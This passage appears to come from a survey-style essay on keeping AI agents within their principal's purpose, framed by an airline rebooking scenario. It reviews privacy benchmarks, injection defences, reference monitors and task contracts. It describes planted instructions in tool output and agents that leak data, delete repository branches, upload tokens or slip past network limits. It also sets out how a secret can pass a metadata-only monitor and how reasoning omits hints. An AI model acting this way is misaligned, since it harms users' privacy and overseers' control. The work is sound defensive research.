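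The hotel's agent might also forward the guest list, with its notes about fridges, to the shuttle bus company. A norm of confidentiality would forbid this, but the airline's agent checked only its own message to the hotel.

Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, try to catch all of these disclosures in advance with a method they call Task-Graph Contextual Integrity. A task graph shows which agents are due to work together and who will pass information to whom. The method approves a piece of information only if every planned transfer is acceptable, given what each recipient has already received:

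TGCI = ⋀ CI(d, u, v, a, ρ | D(v)), for every transfer from u to v along the planned route

Here d is the subject, u the sender, v the recipient, a the type of information, ρ the transmission principle, and D(v) the record of what v has received. The large ∧ means that every transfer must pass.

In the airline's case, the planned route runs from the airline to the hotel and then to the shuttle company. The hotel may need the note about the fridge, but the bus driver does not. The method's two modes treat this case differently. Full-Scope would keep the note from the hotel because a later recipient should not have it. Auto-Region would give the hotel the note but remove it from the hotel's message to the shuttle company. Auto-Region therefore requires control over the hotel's outgoing messages, which an airline would not normally have. Wu and colleagues assume that all the agents communicate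 through a system that can inspect and block what they send.

They tested the method on 144 invented cases from health care, finance, human resources and everyday life. Each had four agents, one or two of them compromised, and 30 stored facts, only seven of which the agents needed to answer the user's questions. In the main set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 did the work and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the flows:

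| Protection | Unauthorized disclosures per run | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Check when a fact leaves memory | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Check at every transfer | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Wu and colleagues report reductions of 85.8% and 94.1% relative to a baseline that checks a fact when it leaves memory. That baseline accounts for each recipient's history but doesn't check messages between agents. The reductions are about 76% and 90% relative to a check at every transfer, so looking ahead still helps a great deal. Looking ahead also depends on a competent judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the judging, Full-Scope's share of correct answers fell to 62.2%, compared with 81.0% without protection.

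For an agent that sets its own subgoals, the system's greatest weakness is that the task graph stays fixed during the task. Wu and colleagues leave replanning to future work, and their system blocks messages to anyone outside the plan. If the first hotel is full and the agent chooses another, it cannot message the second hotel until somebody redraws the graph. If the agent is allowed to redraw the graph itself, it sets its own limits on whom it can message.

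The method also assumes that a recipient's extra knowledge never makes a disclosure more acceptable. The regular guest with diabetes is a counterexample. The assumption matters because the system's record includes facts approved but not yet delivered. A judge that treated a recorded fact as already known might release it to a hotel that had never received it.

### Checking a plan for leaks

PrivacyFlow, a system built by Staab and colleagues, needs no fixed graph. For each request, the agent drafts a plan and notes who created each piece of information, in what context and for what purpose. It also estimates what each recipient already knows. A separate step then simulates what the recipient could infer from the new message. In an early trial, a meeting agenda that mentioned deviations from procedure and "remediation actions" would have revealed a confidential audit to the manager being audited.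 After a further check against the norms, the system carries out the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

Staab and colleagues also built a benchmark, PrivacyBench, with 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. An agent works through a user's email, calendar and notes over several tasks while new messages arrive. Each sensitive fact has a list, hidden from the agent, of people who may know it. The agent can complete every task without telling anyone outside that list.

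Without PrivacyFlow, six models kept to these lists in 68.1% to 89.5% of tasks, but they completed only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences without a leak. Repetition would produce roughly this drop, since an agent with an 89.5% chance of avoiding a leak in each task has a 0.895⁶ ≈ 51% chance of completing six tasks without one. Most leaks happened in tasks that the agent completed successfully, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed them.

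PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with leaks by 53–80%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of sequences without a leak rose from 52.9% to 75.1%, while the average task-completion score fell only slightly, from 0.970 to 0.942. DeepSeek V3.2 gained more privacy, but its score fell from 0.902 to 0.716. Simply telling models to protect the user's privacy changed the share of tasks without leaks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

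Asking the user can improve these figures without solving the problem. GPT-5.4 asked for approval in 89.4% of tasks. If user-approved plans count as safe, the share of its sequences that leaked nothing and were at least half successful rises from 69.9% to 98.2%. But the "user" was another language model that accepted most proposals. An airline employee who received that many questions during a storm might also accept most of them, with much the same effect on privacy.

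PrivacyFlow does not enforce its plans either. The model that carries out a plan gets a list of approved information as guidance and can depart from it. In a sample of 200 leaks that remained with PrivacyFlow in use, half occurred because the planner chose more revealing content than the task needed, such as a full street address to confirm a postcode.

### How often agents send too much

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much worse results from AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 office tasks in 11 applications. Across 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. In one example, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent included details from the candidate's background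 check.

Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in only 10.5% of tasks on PrivacyBench. The difference comes at least partly from how Guo and colleagues chose their tasks. They reworded instructions to create opportunities for oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that would make sense on its own. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenClaw, had leaked. Their figures are useful for comparing agents on difficult tasks, but they don't show how often an agent leaks in ordinary use.

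On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details they were supposed to protect, but only 17.1% of the credit card information. They seem to recognise obviously sensitive data but to be careless with the kind an airline handles all day, which is worrying for airlines. The software around the model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code. Repeating tasks helps to reveal the risk, as the share with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points over five attempts.

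Better models may not be enough. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on company workflows in which information essential to the task appears alongside sensitive information. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) summarizes *CI-Work* as finding that larger models and deeper reasoning did not solve the problem.

Dong and colleagues tested whether stating the purpose helps. In their August 2026 study, five models had to draft a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income and occupation they could see. In most sessions, a memo claimed that the offer needed these details, with increasing pressure such as a warning that the launch would fail without them. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four versions of the privacy rule, which gave 30 sessions for each rule:

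| Privacy rule | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None stated | 66.7% |
| Share as little as possible | 60.0% |
| Do not share these four details | 46.7% |
| Do not share them for this purpose and destination, whatever any memo says | 26.7% |

The most explicit rule worked best. Under it, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, but the three Claude models, all older than Claude Opus 5, still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. This rule added both a purpose and a statement that it overrode the memo, so the study does not show which addition helped. With only 30 sessions per rule, the true leak rate under this one could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Dong and colleagues intercepted every message before it was sent, so the leaks were attempted disclosures that a check outside the model could still have stopped.

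### The charge of misapplying the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that research of this kind uses the vocabulary of contextual integrity without applying the theory. They checked nine earlier works on language models against four of the theory's central claims: that privacy is appropriate flow, that norms decide what is appropriate, that a flow has five parameters, and that an analyst has to evaluate the norms themselves. Seven used all five parameters, but only one adopted the theory's definition of privacy. None used genuine norms or mentioned the method for evaluating them.

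Their main complaint is that some of the works replace norms with laws, or with people's answers about what they would find acceptable. A law may permit what a norm forbids, such as photographing a stranger on a train. A norm can also override individual preferences. Doctors in the United States, for example, have to report certain diseases to the authorities even if the patient would rather they did not, because this serves public health. Researchers also tend to use "context" to mean the details of one task, whereas in the theory it means a whole area of social life. Tsai and Bagdasarian use the word in the narrower sense when they have a model write a policy for each request.

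The criticism predates the 2026 benchmarks but applies to them fairly well. Guo and colleagues had a language model play three people with different attitudes to privacy, and protected a detail only if all three judged that sharing it would be wrong. A model then checked the case against the text of a law or policy. This method combines simulated preferences with legal rules, the two substitutes that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reject. It also leaves out cases on which reasonable people might disagree. Staab and colleagues had language models write both the scenarios and the lists of who may know what.

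Wu and colleagues concede some of this, saying that their policies may contain "culturally contingent assumptions" and do not represent universal norms. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider also contributed to a 2026 paper on open problems in agents' privacy and security, alongside many others, including several researchers whose work the 2025 article had criticised. Staab and colleagues summarise that paper as arguing that agents should uphold contextual norms by design.

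How much the charge matters depends on what a principal wants from these tools. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the framework are useful for checking compliance, as long as researchers do not claim to have measured privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. An airline that has decided who may receive which details can use the benchmarks to measure how often agents ignore that decision, but not to judge whether the decision was correct.

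Another criticism is that the measurements may be unreliable, because models' judgments about flows can change with the wording of a question or the order of the possible answers. None of the nine works controlled for this. A language model that judges whether another model has leaked something might have the same weakness, although Guo and colleagues found high agreement between their judge and human reviewers.

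### Norms for situations nobody foresaw

Thornton and colleagues point out that the 2006 logic takes norms as an input. HIPAA limits who may see a clinical record, but it does not specify which nurse in a clinic may see a particular patient's record, so some person or institution has to decide.

One study tested whether language models could make access decisions. Six models in seven configurations labelled each of an invented clinic's 105 documents with its sensitivity and the roles that should have access. They identified the sensitivity correctly for 78–86% of the documents, but the worst configuration listed the right roles for only 23%. Repeating the same request five times changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 possible access decisions, depending on the configuration. On real disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the most accurate configuration still allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures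 that the law prohibited.

The human labels for the clinic were also the researchers' opinions, so a wrong answer there means only that the model disagreed with them. The model's different answers to identical requests are harder to excuse, because they are inconsistent regardless of who is right. Thornton and colleagues therefore want an accountable person to write the policy and ordinary software to enforce it before the model sees any document.

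This works for a clinic, where the roles and documents change slowly. In the storm, every hotel might be full by midnight, and residents might offer spare rooms on a community website. The airline's agent proposes to send these hosts the passengers' names, ages and family details. The airline has no rule for the hosts, who are neither hotels nor friends. Under the theory, this is a lacuna that requires an evaluation, whereas under the logic the message is forbidden because no positive norm allows it. Thornton and colleagues' software would also block it by default.

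Refusing protects the passengers' data but leaves them to sleep on the airport floor. One alternative is to use norms collected from the public. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to gather the majority's norms and turn them into rules that software can check, in *Crowdsourcing Verifiable Contextual Integrity Norms*. But nobody can run a survey at midnight, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu now regard surveys of preferences as only a starting point. The agent could evaluate the flow itself, but the clinic experiment gives little reason to trust its answer. The airline would do better to have a staff member on duty who can make a single decision for all the passengers.

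The staff member might also notice that the agent is sending information in the wrong direction. The hosts published their offers so that stranded travellers would see them. If the agent instead sends each passenger the list of rooms, passengers can decide which hosts to contact and what to tell them, and the airline does not have to disclose anything about its passengers.

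## Keeping subgoals within the purpose while the agent runs

The airline can have someone on duty to decide about residents' spare rooms, but the agent will set hundreds of other subgoals that night, and software has to check most of them. Researchers have developed several tests for this. A contribution test accepts a subgoal if it helps with the user's task. An attenuation test is stricter and accepts a subgoal only if it needs no more authority than the agent received. A refinement test is stricter still and accepts a subgoal only if the task already allowed everything the subgoal could lead to.

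### Asking whether a step helps

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built an early contribution test as a defence against injection attacks. Because an injected instruction can look harmless, they tested whether instructions serve the user rather than whether they are dangerous. In one example, a user wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, and the menu's footer tells assistants to add instructions and costs for every other dish. The footer's instruction is not dangerous, but the user did not ask for that information.

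Task Shield uses a language model to extract every instruction from the user's messages, the agent's plans and the output of its tools. The model then scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction e contributes to each of the user's own instructions t₁, t₂ and so on, and Task Shield adds up the scores:

C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + …

Task Shield flags an instruction only if its total score is 0. When a user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high because the agent needs that information. When a user wants to share a budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score because the search is reasonable but may find nothing. Task Shield blocks flagged tool calls and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

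Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. The strongest attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against an unprotected GPT-4o and in 2.1% with Task Shield. Under attack, the agent completed 69.8% of its proper tasks with Task Shield and 50.1% without it. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could adapt to the model that does the scoring.

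A contribution test suits these attacks because an attacker's goal usually has nothing to do with the user's. But a subgoal that the agent invents while planning nearly always has some connection to the user's goal. None of the airline agent's subgoals would score exactly 0. It reads medical notes to find suitable seats, and predicts who will tolerate a late flight because someone has to fly last. Even the preference file could help tonight if a replacement flight is also cancelled and the agent has to rebook the same people.

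A higher threshold would not solve this, because the score measures only how useful a step is, not how much it harms other people. Reading everyone's medical notes might score higher than searching for a missing phone number, since the search may fail. A contribution test also allows redundant steps, which the planning account of Tschantz and colleagues rules out, and steps with a less intrusive alternative, which the GDPR rules out.

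### Judges in current products

Contribution tests now run in widely used software. In the Chrome browser, a model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether each of the agent's planned actions serves the user's stated goal. If an action does not, the agent has to stop or replan. According to Google, the critic receives only metadata about the action, which makes the critic harder for a malicious web page to influence. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task, which is a form of attenuation.

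Claude Code has an auto mode in which a classifier model, instead of the user, decides which actions to allow or block. Anthropic built it partly because of incidents its own engineers had with agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. In each case, the agent took initiative that the user did not intend.

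An automated judge is much better than a tired person at stopping clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which the company replaced one approval prompt per session with such a command. Human testers blocked 13.6% of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked only about 5%.

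Overeager actions are closer to the subgoal problem. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 such actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed tool call but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval.

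*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) replaces the single judgment with narrower ones. Its system, ProvenanceGuard, checks whether the tool suits the current subtask and whether details such as amounts and recipients come from the request or from earlier results. It then checks whether the request leaves only one reasonable action. The judging model does not see the proposed action during this last check, because seeing it might lead the model to rationalise the agent's choice.

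On average across 11 models, a judge with a plain prompt passed 44.3% of the misaligned runs in one benchmark, while ProvenanceGuard passed 2.1%. In a second benchmark, the judge passed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard passed 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the successful runs in the second benchmark, 13.0% compared with 31.2% for the judge. The runs in both benchmarks were short, averaging just over two steps.

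ProvenanceGuard would still miss much of what the airline's agent does. The formal framework requires a subtask to contribute to the user's request, but the program takes the subtask from the agent's own plan and checks only that the tool is relevant to it. If the agent's subtask is "save passengers' preferences", a tool that writes to the customer database is relevant. ProvenanceGuard also skips tools that only read, so it would never check the agent's access to the medical notes. The rule about one reasonable action would interrupt the agent whenever several later flights suited a passenger equally well, though the rule is sensible when a user says only "handle it".

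*Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead uses fixed rules to decide most cases and a language model to judge the rest. Suppose a user says "pay the bill from bills.txt". The account number in the file is new, but the user asked the agent to use it. The model decides whether the number came from the file's ordinary content or from a passage containing instructions. This is easier to determine than whether a payment contributes to the task, but it only helps against attackers.

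A judge also has to consider each step and the run as a whole. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that suggests recipes, as the user asked, but also records the conversation in the room. The run as a whole may still serve the request, but the recording does not. Each step can also seem to help while the steps together produce something the principal never wanted.

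### Passing on less authority

Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that nobody can list every action an agent might take, so limiting the resources it can reach is more practical. These limits should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. This narrowing, called attenuation, applies whether or not a step is useful.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, enforce such limits with a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every protected action before it takes effect. Each agent holds a grant with seven parts:

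G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

For the airline, the grants might look like this:

| Part of the grant | Airline's main agent | Agent that books rooms |
|---|---|---|
| h: holder | Main agent | Room agent |
| p: purpose | rebook | rebook/rooms |
| L: data labels | Name, arrival time, medical | Name, arrival time |
| O: operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Send |
| S: recipients | Booking system, hotels | Hotels |
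| d: further delegations allowed | 1 | 0 |
| r: revoked | No | No |

An agent may take an action only if it holds an active grant that covers the action's purpose, operation, data and recipient. When it delegates, the new grant, marked with primes, has to satisfy

p′ ≤ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d

where p′ ≤ p means that the new purpose falls within the old one. If the main agent gives the room agent the full records by mistake, the monitor still refuses to let the room agent send anything labelled "medical". Revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it, so a cancelled task leaves no helper at work.

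Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five kinds of office work with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In 90 runs, half of them with planted instructions, the model proposed 102 unsafe actions. Without the monitor, data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs. With the monitor, data leaked in 9 of the 45, and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks. A newer model might propose fewer unsafe actions, but the monitor's decisions do not depend on the model.

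The purposes in these grants are only text strings arranged like folder names. The monitor accepts "rebook/rooms" as part of "rebook" because it begins with "rebook/", so it would accept "rebook/preferences" too. It would block saving the preference file only if the file's location was missing from the list of recipients. In the researchers' tests, the monitor stopped attacks that exploited these prefixes because the limits on data and recipients still applied. When they gave a grant a broader purpose, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate transmissions, although a broader permission should allow more. The monitor therefore checks whether strings match, which reveals little about what an action is for.

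The monitor also enforces whatever grant it is given, even a bad one. Adding one outside recipient for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks succeed. Narrowing the helpers' grants doesn't reduce the broad access the airline gave its main agent.

### Recipients that outsiders can watch

All nine remaining leaks came from code review, where the agent has to post a comment that outsiders can read. Code review was one of the five kinds of work, and every attack on it succeeded, so the rate of 0.20 depends on how much of the test was code review. In a further test of three more workflows of this kind, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data.

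Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type could have prevented such leaks. Their proof covers any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, recipient and chain of grants, and ignores the message's content and length. If the agent may write to a recipient whom an outsider can observe, the monitor allows some harmless message to that recipient. A message containing a secret can match the harmless one in all six respects, so the monitor must allow it too, and the outsider can read it.

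In the airline's case, the recipient might be an airport screen that lists delayed passengers. If the agent is allowed to post a brief reason beside each name, it can post "awaiting insulin" as well as "awaiting connection".

The proof assumes that the secret does not change the labels. If everything taken from a medical note reliably kept the note's label, and the screen's grant excluded medical data, the monitor could tell the two messages apart. But an agent can paraphrase a note, and then a rule has to determine whether the paraphrase keeps the label. Labels also cannot help when the task requires the same kind of data that the principal wants to protect. In the code-review test, the grant allowed the comment to include details of an unpublished vulnerability.

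In a test with 26 attacks, a content monitor that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all leaks, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate messages. The researchers recommend using grants for authority and also checking content when outsiders can observe the recipient.

### Declaring the intent beforehand

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) replaces the purpose string with an intent specification. Whoever starts the session writes it before the agent begins. It states the objective in words and lists the permitted types of action, patterns that describe the permitted resources, and resources that are off limits regardless of other permissions. It can also restrict each type of action to particular resources. The agent cannot change the specification, which can only narrow the authority the agent already has.

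The airline could use it to allow reading bookings on the cancelled flights and exclude all others. This is far more informative than "rebook/rooms". The protection comes from the patterns, though, because software can match a booking against a pattern much more easily than against an objective. Somebody still has to translate "rebook the passengers" into patterns, much as PAUTH and Conseca have to turn a request into rules.

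Muruaga tested the system on a fully compromised agent by inserting an attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one, using 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated data, such as calendar entries. Muruaga credits most of this reduction to the intent specification.

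Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used a type of action that the task also needed. In 12 of them, the attacker created a calendar event while the user's task also involved writing something. The airline has the same problem, because booking a patient passenger on the last flight is the same type of action as any other booking.

The restrictions also prevented some legitimate work. In a separate test, the agents' task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points with strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions.

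### Medical notes and then hotels

Suppose the airline limits its agent to the acceptable versions of (b) and (d). The agent may read a passenger's medical note to arrange the help they asked for, and it may send a hotel the passenger's name and arrival time. The airline does not want it to combine the two steps by sending the hotel anything from the note.

DelegateGuard's rule does not prevent this if a single grant covers both steps. The rule checks data and recipients separately, so a grant that includes medical data (for choosing seats) and hotels (for booking rooms) also lets the agent send medical data to hotels. The main agent in the table above has this problem. The airline could instead issue two grants, one for sending medical notes to the booking system and another for sending names to hotels. This works as long as the labels are reliable.

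To prevent forbidden combinations, Muruaga lets a policy include a list X of pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session. If "read medical note" and "message hotel" are such a pair, the software blocks either action once the agent has done the other. Muruaga proves that if X contains at least one pair of action types required for each prohibited outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. The list has to be complete. In 544 test cases of data theft, the full list stopped every attack, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair.

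This ban would severely disrupt the airline's response to the storm. If one session covers the whole storm, the agent cannot message a hotel about anyone once it has opened the first medical note. Booking all the rooms first would not help, because the agent could not open any medical notes afterward. With a separate session for each passenger, only the passengers who had asked for medical help would be left without a room.

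The declared intent might also override the ban. In Muruaga's system, this happens when the intent explicitly authorises both types of action in a prohibited pair. An instruction to arrange medical help and find rooms would authorise both, so the airline would lose the protection on the task it wrote the rule for. Muruaga's longer rules, which forbid actions in a particular order, do not allow such overrides.

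Splitting the work between two agents would be safer. One reads the notes and arranges help, while the other books rooms and receives only names and arrival times. But a passenger who uses a wheelchair may need an accessible room, and then the hotel has to learn something about their condition. A sensible rule would let the agent tell the hotel once the passenger has agreed, but a list of forbidden pairs cannot express that.

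### Checking every change of plan

Zhu and Wang can express such a rule because their system keeps track of the order of events. The principal first approves a root task contract, which gives the starting point and the following terms in a fixed vocabulary:

- L, the permitted sequences of actions;
- B, the forbidden states;
- Q, the condition that has to hold when the task is finished;
- R, the resources the agent may use;
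- O, the obligations it still has to meet.

The agent's subgoals form a graph below this contract. Adding a subgoal, replacing one, delegating it or combining the results of several all change the graph, and the agent needs permission for each change before it takes effect. It submits a structured description of the change with evidence that the change stays within the task. The checker gives no weight to explanations in ordinary language. Its central condition is

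K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L

Here K_new contains every sequence of actions that the new subgoal could still lead to, and K_parent contains those already possible under its parent goal. The sequence t records the agent's actions so far, and t⁻¹L contains every continuation of t that the contract permits. A new subgoal can therefore narrow the agent's options or leave them unchanged, but it cannot add any.

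In the example of the failed software release, an agent that has selected the unreviewed version may stop, record the review, or record it and then send traffic. If the agent adopts the goal "production responds" and drops the review, its new plan starts by sending traffic. The permitted set does not include that continuation, so the checker rejects the plan before the agent can send any traffic.

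A subgoal also may not expand the agent's resources or drop an obligation, and completing it must satisfy the goal above it. The airline's agent could not replace "every passenger has a seat" with "no passenger has complained", because a passenger who hasn't complained may still have no seat. If the policy or a relevant fact changes, earlier permissions lapse until the checker reviews them again, so the airport's reopening would suspend the agent's outdated plan. A second check takes place just before each action.

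The airline could use the contract to make the passenger's agreement a condition of telling the hotel about their needs. It would permit this sequence:

read note → arrange help → record consent → tell hotel about access needs

It would not permit the same sequence without that consent. Sending only a name and arrival time would be a separate action that needs no consent, so every passenger could still get a room.

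For this to work, the airline has to register reading a note as a controlled action, which the model allows. It also has to give the hotel message fixed fields, since the agent could mention a passenger's knee in a free-text line. If the same language model reads the note and writes the message, deleting the note from its files does not remove the text the model has already processed.

### The 48 drifted cases

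Zhu and Wang tested their system on 48 pairs of cases. Each pair has the same contract, starting point and tools, but the agent stays within the task in one case and drifts in the other. They compared the full mechanism with several simpler controls, including these:

| Control | Drifted cases let through | Cases reaching a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 44 | 33 |
| Permitted actions and resources for each goal | 39 | 33 |
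| Declared purpose checked at each step | 39 | 33 |
| Check of the whole planned sequence | 11 | 0 |
| Full mechanism | 0 | 0 |

Every control completed all 48 proper cases, so the full mechanism's extra strictness cost nothing here.

Checking the declared purpose at each step did no better than a fixed list of actions and resources for each goal. The check used the current subgoal's purpose but ignored how that subgoal fitted into the rest of the task. Once an agent has adopted a drifted subgoal, its steps can match that subgoal perfectly. However, the check in this test was a simple rule, so the result does not show how well a language model would have judged the same cases.

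Checking the whole planned sequence prevented every forbidden state but let through 11 cases. In five the agent widened its resources, in five it relied on an outdated permission, and in one it combined subgoals without complete evidence. Most of the improvement over a purpose check therefore came from checking sequences.

Zhu and Wang wrote the drifted cases themselves. The 48 workflows have only 25 distinct structures, and half of the workflows borrow their outline from public benchmarks. No language model planned any of the workflows, though some cases ran through existing agent software. The results are good evidence that the program follows its rules, but they do not show how often a real agent would drift or how many of its good ideas the checker would reject.

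### What the guarantee depends on

Zhu and Wang prove that no protected action can take the agent outside its contract, provided that several assumptions hold, including complete mediation, which means that every protected action passes through the monitor. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, also want a check at every tool call, but in their review of 89 sources they list run-time enforcement among the main unsolved problems. An agent that writes its own programs or gets past its network restrictions, as OpenAI's agent did, may find a route that nobody registered.

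Complete mediation also does not cover what happens inside the model, such as the prediction about patient passengers, which involves no tool call.

The fixed vocabulary takes a lot of work, because somebody has to describe every action and its effects beforehand. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public collections that use a single connection standard. A company needs to describe only the tools it uses, but the descriptions must be accurate, because the proof fails if an action has effects that the model omits.

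The number of possible plans is also a problem. Zhu and Wang's program lists every complete sequence and allows at most 256 for each goal. If a passenger's plan names one flight and one hotel, 16 flights and 16 hotels already make 256 plans. When the agent combines subgoals that can run side by side, the program has to consider every order in which their steps could mix. For plans of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the number of orders is at most

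(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + …)! / (ℓ₁! × ℓ₂! × …)

Two passengers with four steps each give 70 possible orders of steps, and three passengers give 34,650. The program blocks any case with too many orders for it to list, which protects the data but may leave passengers without seats. Authorising a change of plan took a median of about 84 microseconds on the researchers' computer, which is fast enough for small tasks.

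The airline could avoid these large numbers by giving each passenger a separate contract. But then no contract would cover patterns across passengers, such as the same kind of person always getting the last flight, or what a hotel could learn by comparing messages about different guests. Task-Graph Contextual Integrity tracks what each recipient has received, but it requires a fixed plan. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation as another major gap in current systems.

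The proof also covers only one principal and one contract at a time. The airline can control what its agent sends to the hotel's agent, but the hotel is a separate principal with its own purposes. Zhu and Wang have no rule for resolving conflicts between principals, so their checker rejects any attempt to combine tasks from two of them.

Above all, the contract the principal approves has to match what the principal intends. A language model may draft the contract, but the system does not check whether the draft matches "rebook the passengers". If the contract lists only hotels, the agent cannot send passengers' details to residents with spare rooms until the airline approves a new contract and a new run starts. That delay is reasonable when strangers would receive personal data, but harder to justify when the agent has only found a seat on a partner airline that nobody thought to list.

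In principle, a contract can be less rigid. The mathematical model allows one that permits any sequence of bookings, as long as the agent never sends medical information to a hotel without consent. Checking a new plan against such a rule is a well-understood problem if the plan and the rule can both be represented as finite-state machines, which are simple models with a fixed number of states. The existing program cannot store this kind of contract because it needs a finite list of complete sequences. Zhu and Wang suggest that larger systems use symbolic methods instead.

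## Whether an agent's stated reasons show what it acted for

When the physician sends out a patient's record, the log can fit both treatment and profit, and he never has to write down which he was pursuing. But agents built on language models usually write out a plan and reasons as they work. Zhu and Wang's checker ignores this text when authorising a change of plan, but an auditor can still read it afterwards. If the airline's agent wrote "she never complains, so she can fly last", the auditor would seem to have the missing evidence of purpose.

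### The case for reading the plan

The agent writes its plan before it acts, so it can't tailor the plan to an accusation that comes later. The airline can log every word, and people or software can compare the log with the instruction to rebook the passengers.

There is also evidence that agents carry out the decisions they state. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker and state each decision on a separate line before acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted differently from its stated decision in only 0.7% of cases. When software had to find the decision in the agent's free-form text, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4%, largely because the agent mentioned several options and the software picked the wrong one. An auditor should therefore make the agent record its decision in a fixed field.

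Okcu and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can influence its action. When they inserted the reasoning from one grid-world decision into another, the model's move followed the inserted reasoning.

But their work also shows that a model may choose an action before it finishes writing its plan. They interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it pick a move. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. This was one small model in a maze, but an auditor can't assume that the second half of a plan helped produce the decision.

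The stated decision may also contradict the stated reasons. In one poker hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and wrote down a rule under which it should raise. It then called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". About a third of the errors that Wang could classify were contradictions like this, and nearly all of those were too cautious. The airline's agent could likewise write "tight connections first" and then put somebody else first. An auditor would catch this only by checking each decision against the rule.

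### Tests with planted hints

To check whether written reasoning includes what drove an answer, researchers need to know the cause, so they often plant one. In a 2025 study, Anthropic added a suggested answer, such as "the answer is C", to questions for reasoning models. The models usually chose that answer, though they would often have chosen another without it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the paper cites other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate how much the reasoning leaves out.

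One definition of faithful reasoning sets four conditions: the steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and they must be sound. The third matters most for purpose limitation, because an agent could list ten true reasons for giving a passenger the late flight and still omit the one the auditor was looking for, which is that she is patient.

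Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight models with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which they followed one:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning and its answer | 32.4% |
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

An auditor who had only the final answers would have missed about two thirds of the cases. The reasoning appears to reveal many more of them, but Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "metadata", and a professor's opinion can appear in the reasoning without any statement that the model followed it.

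### Biased estimates and claims of honesty

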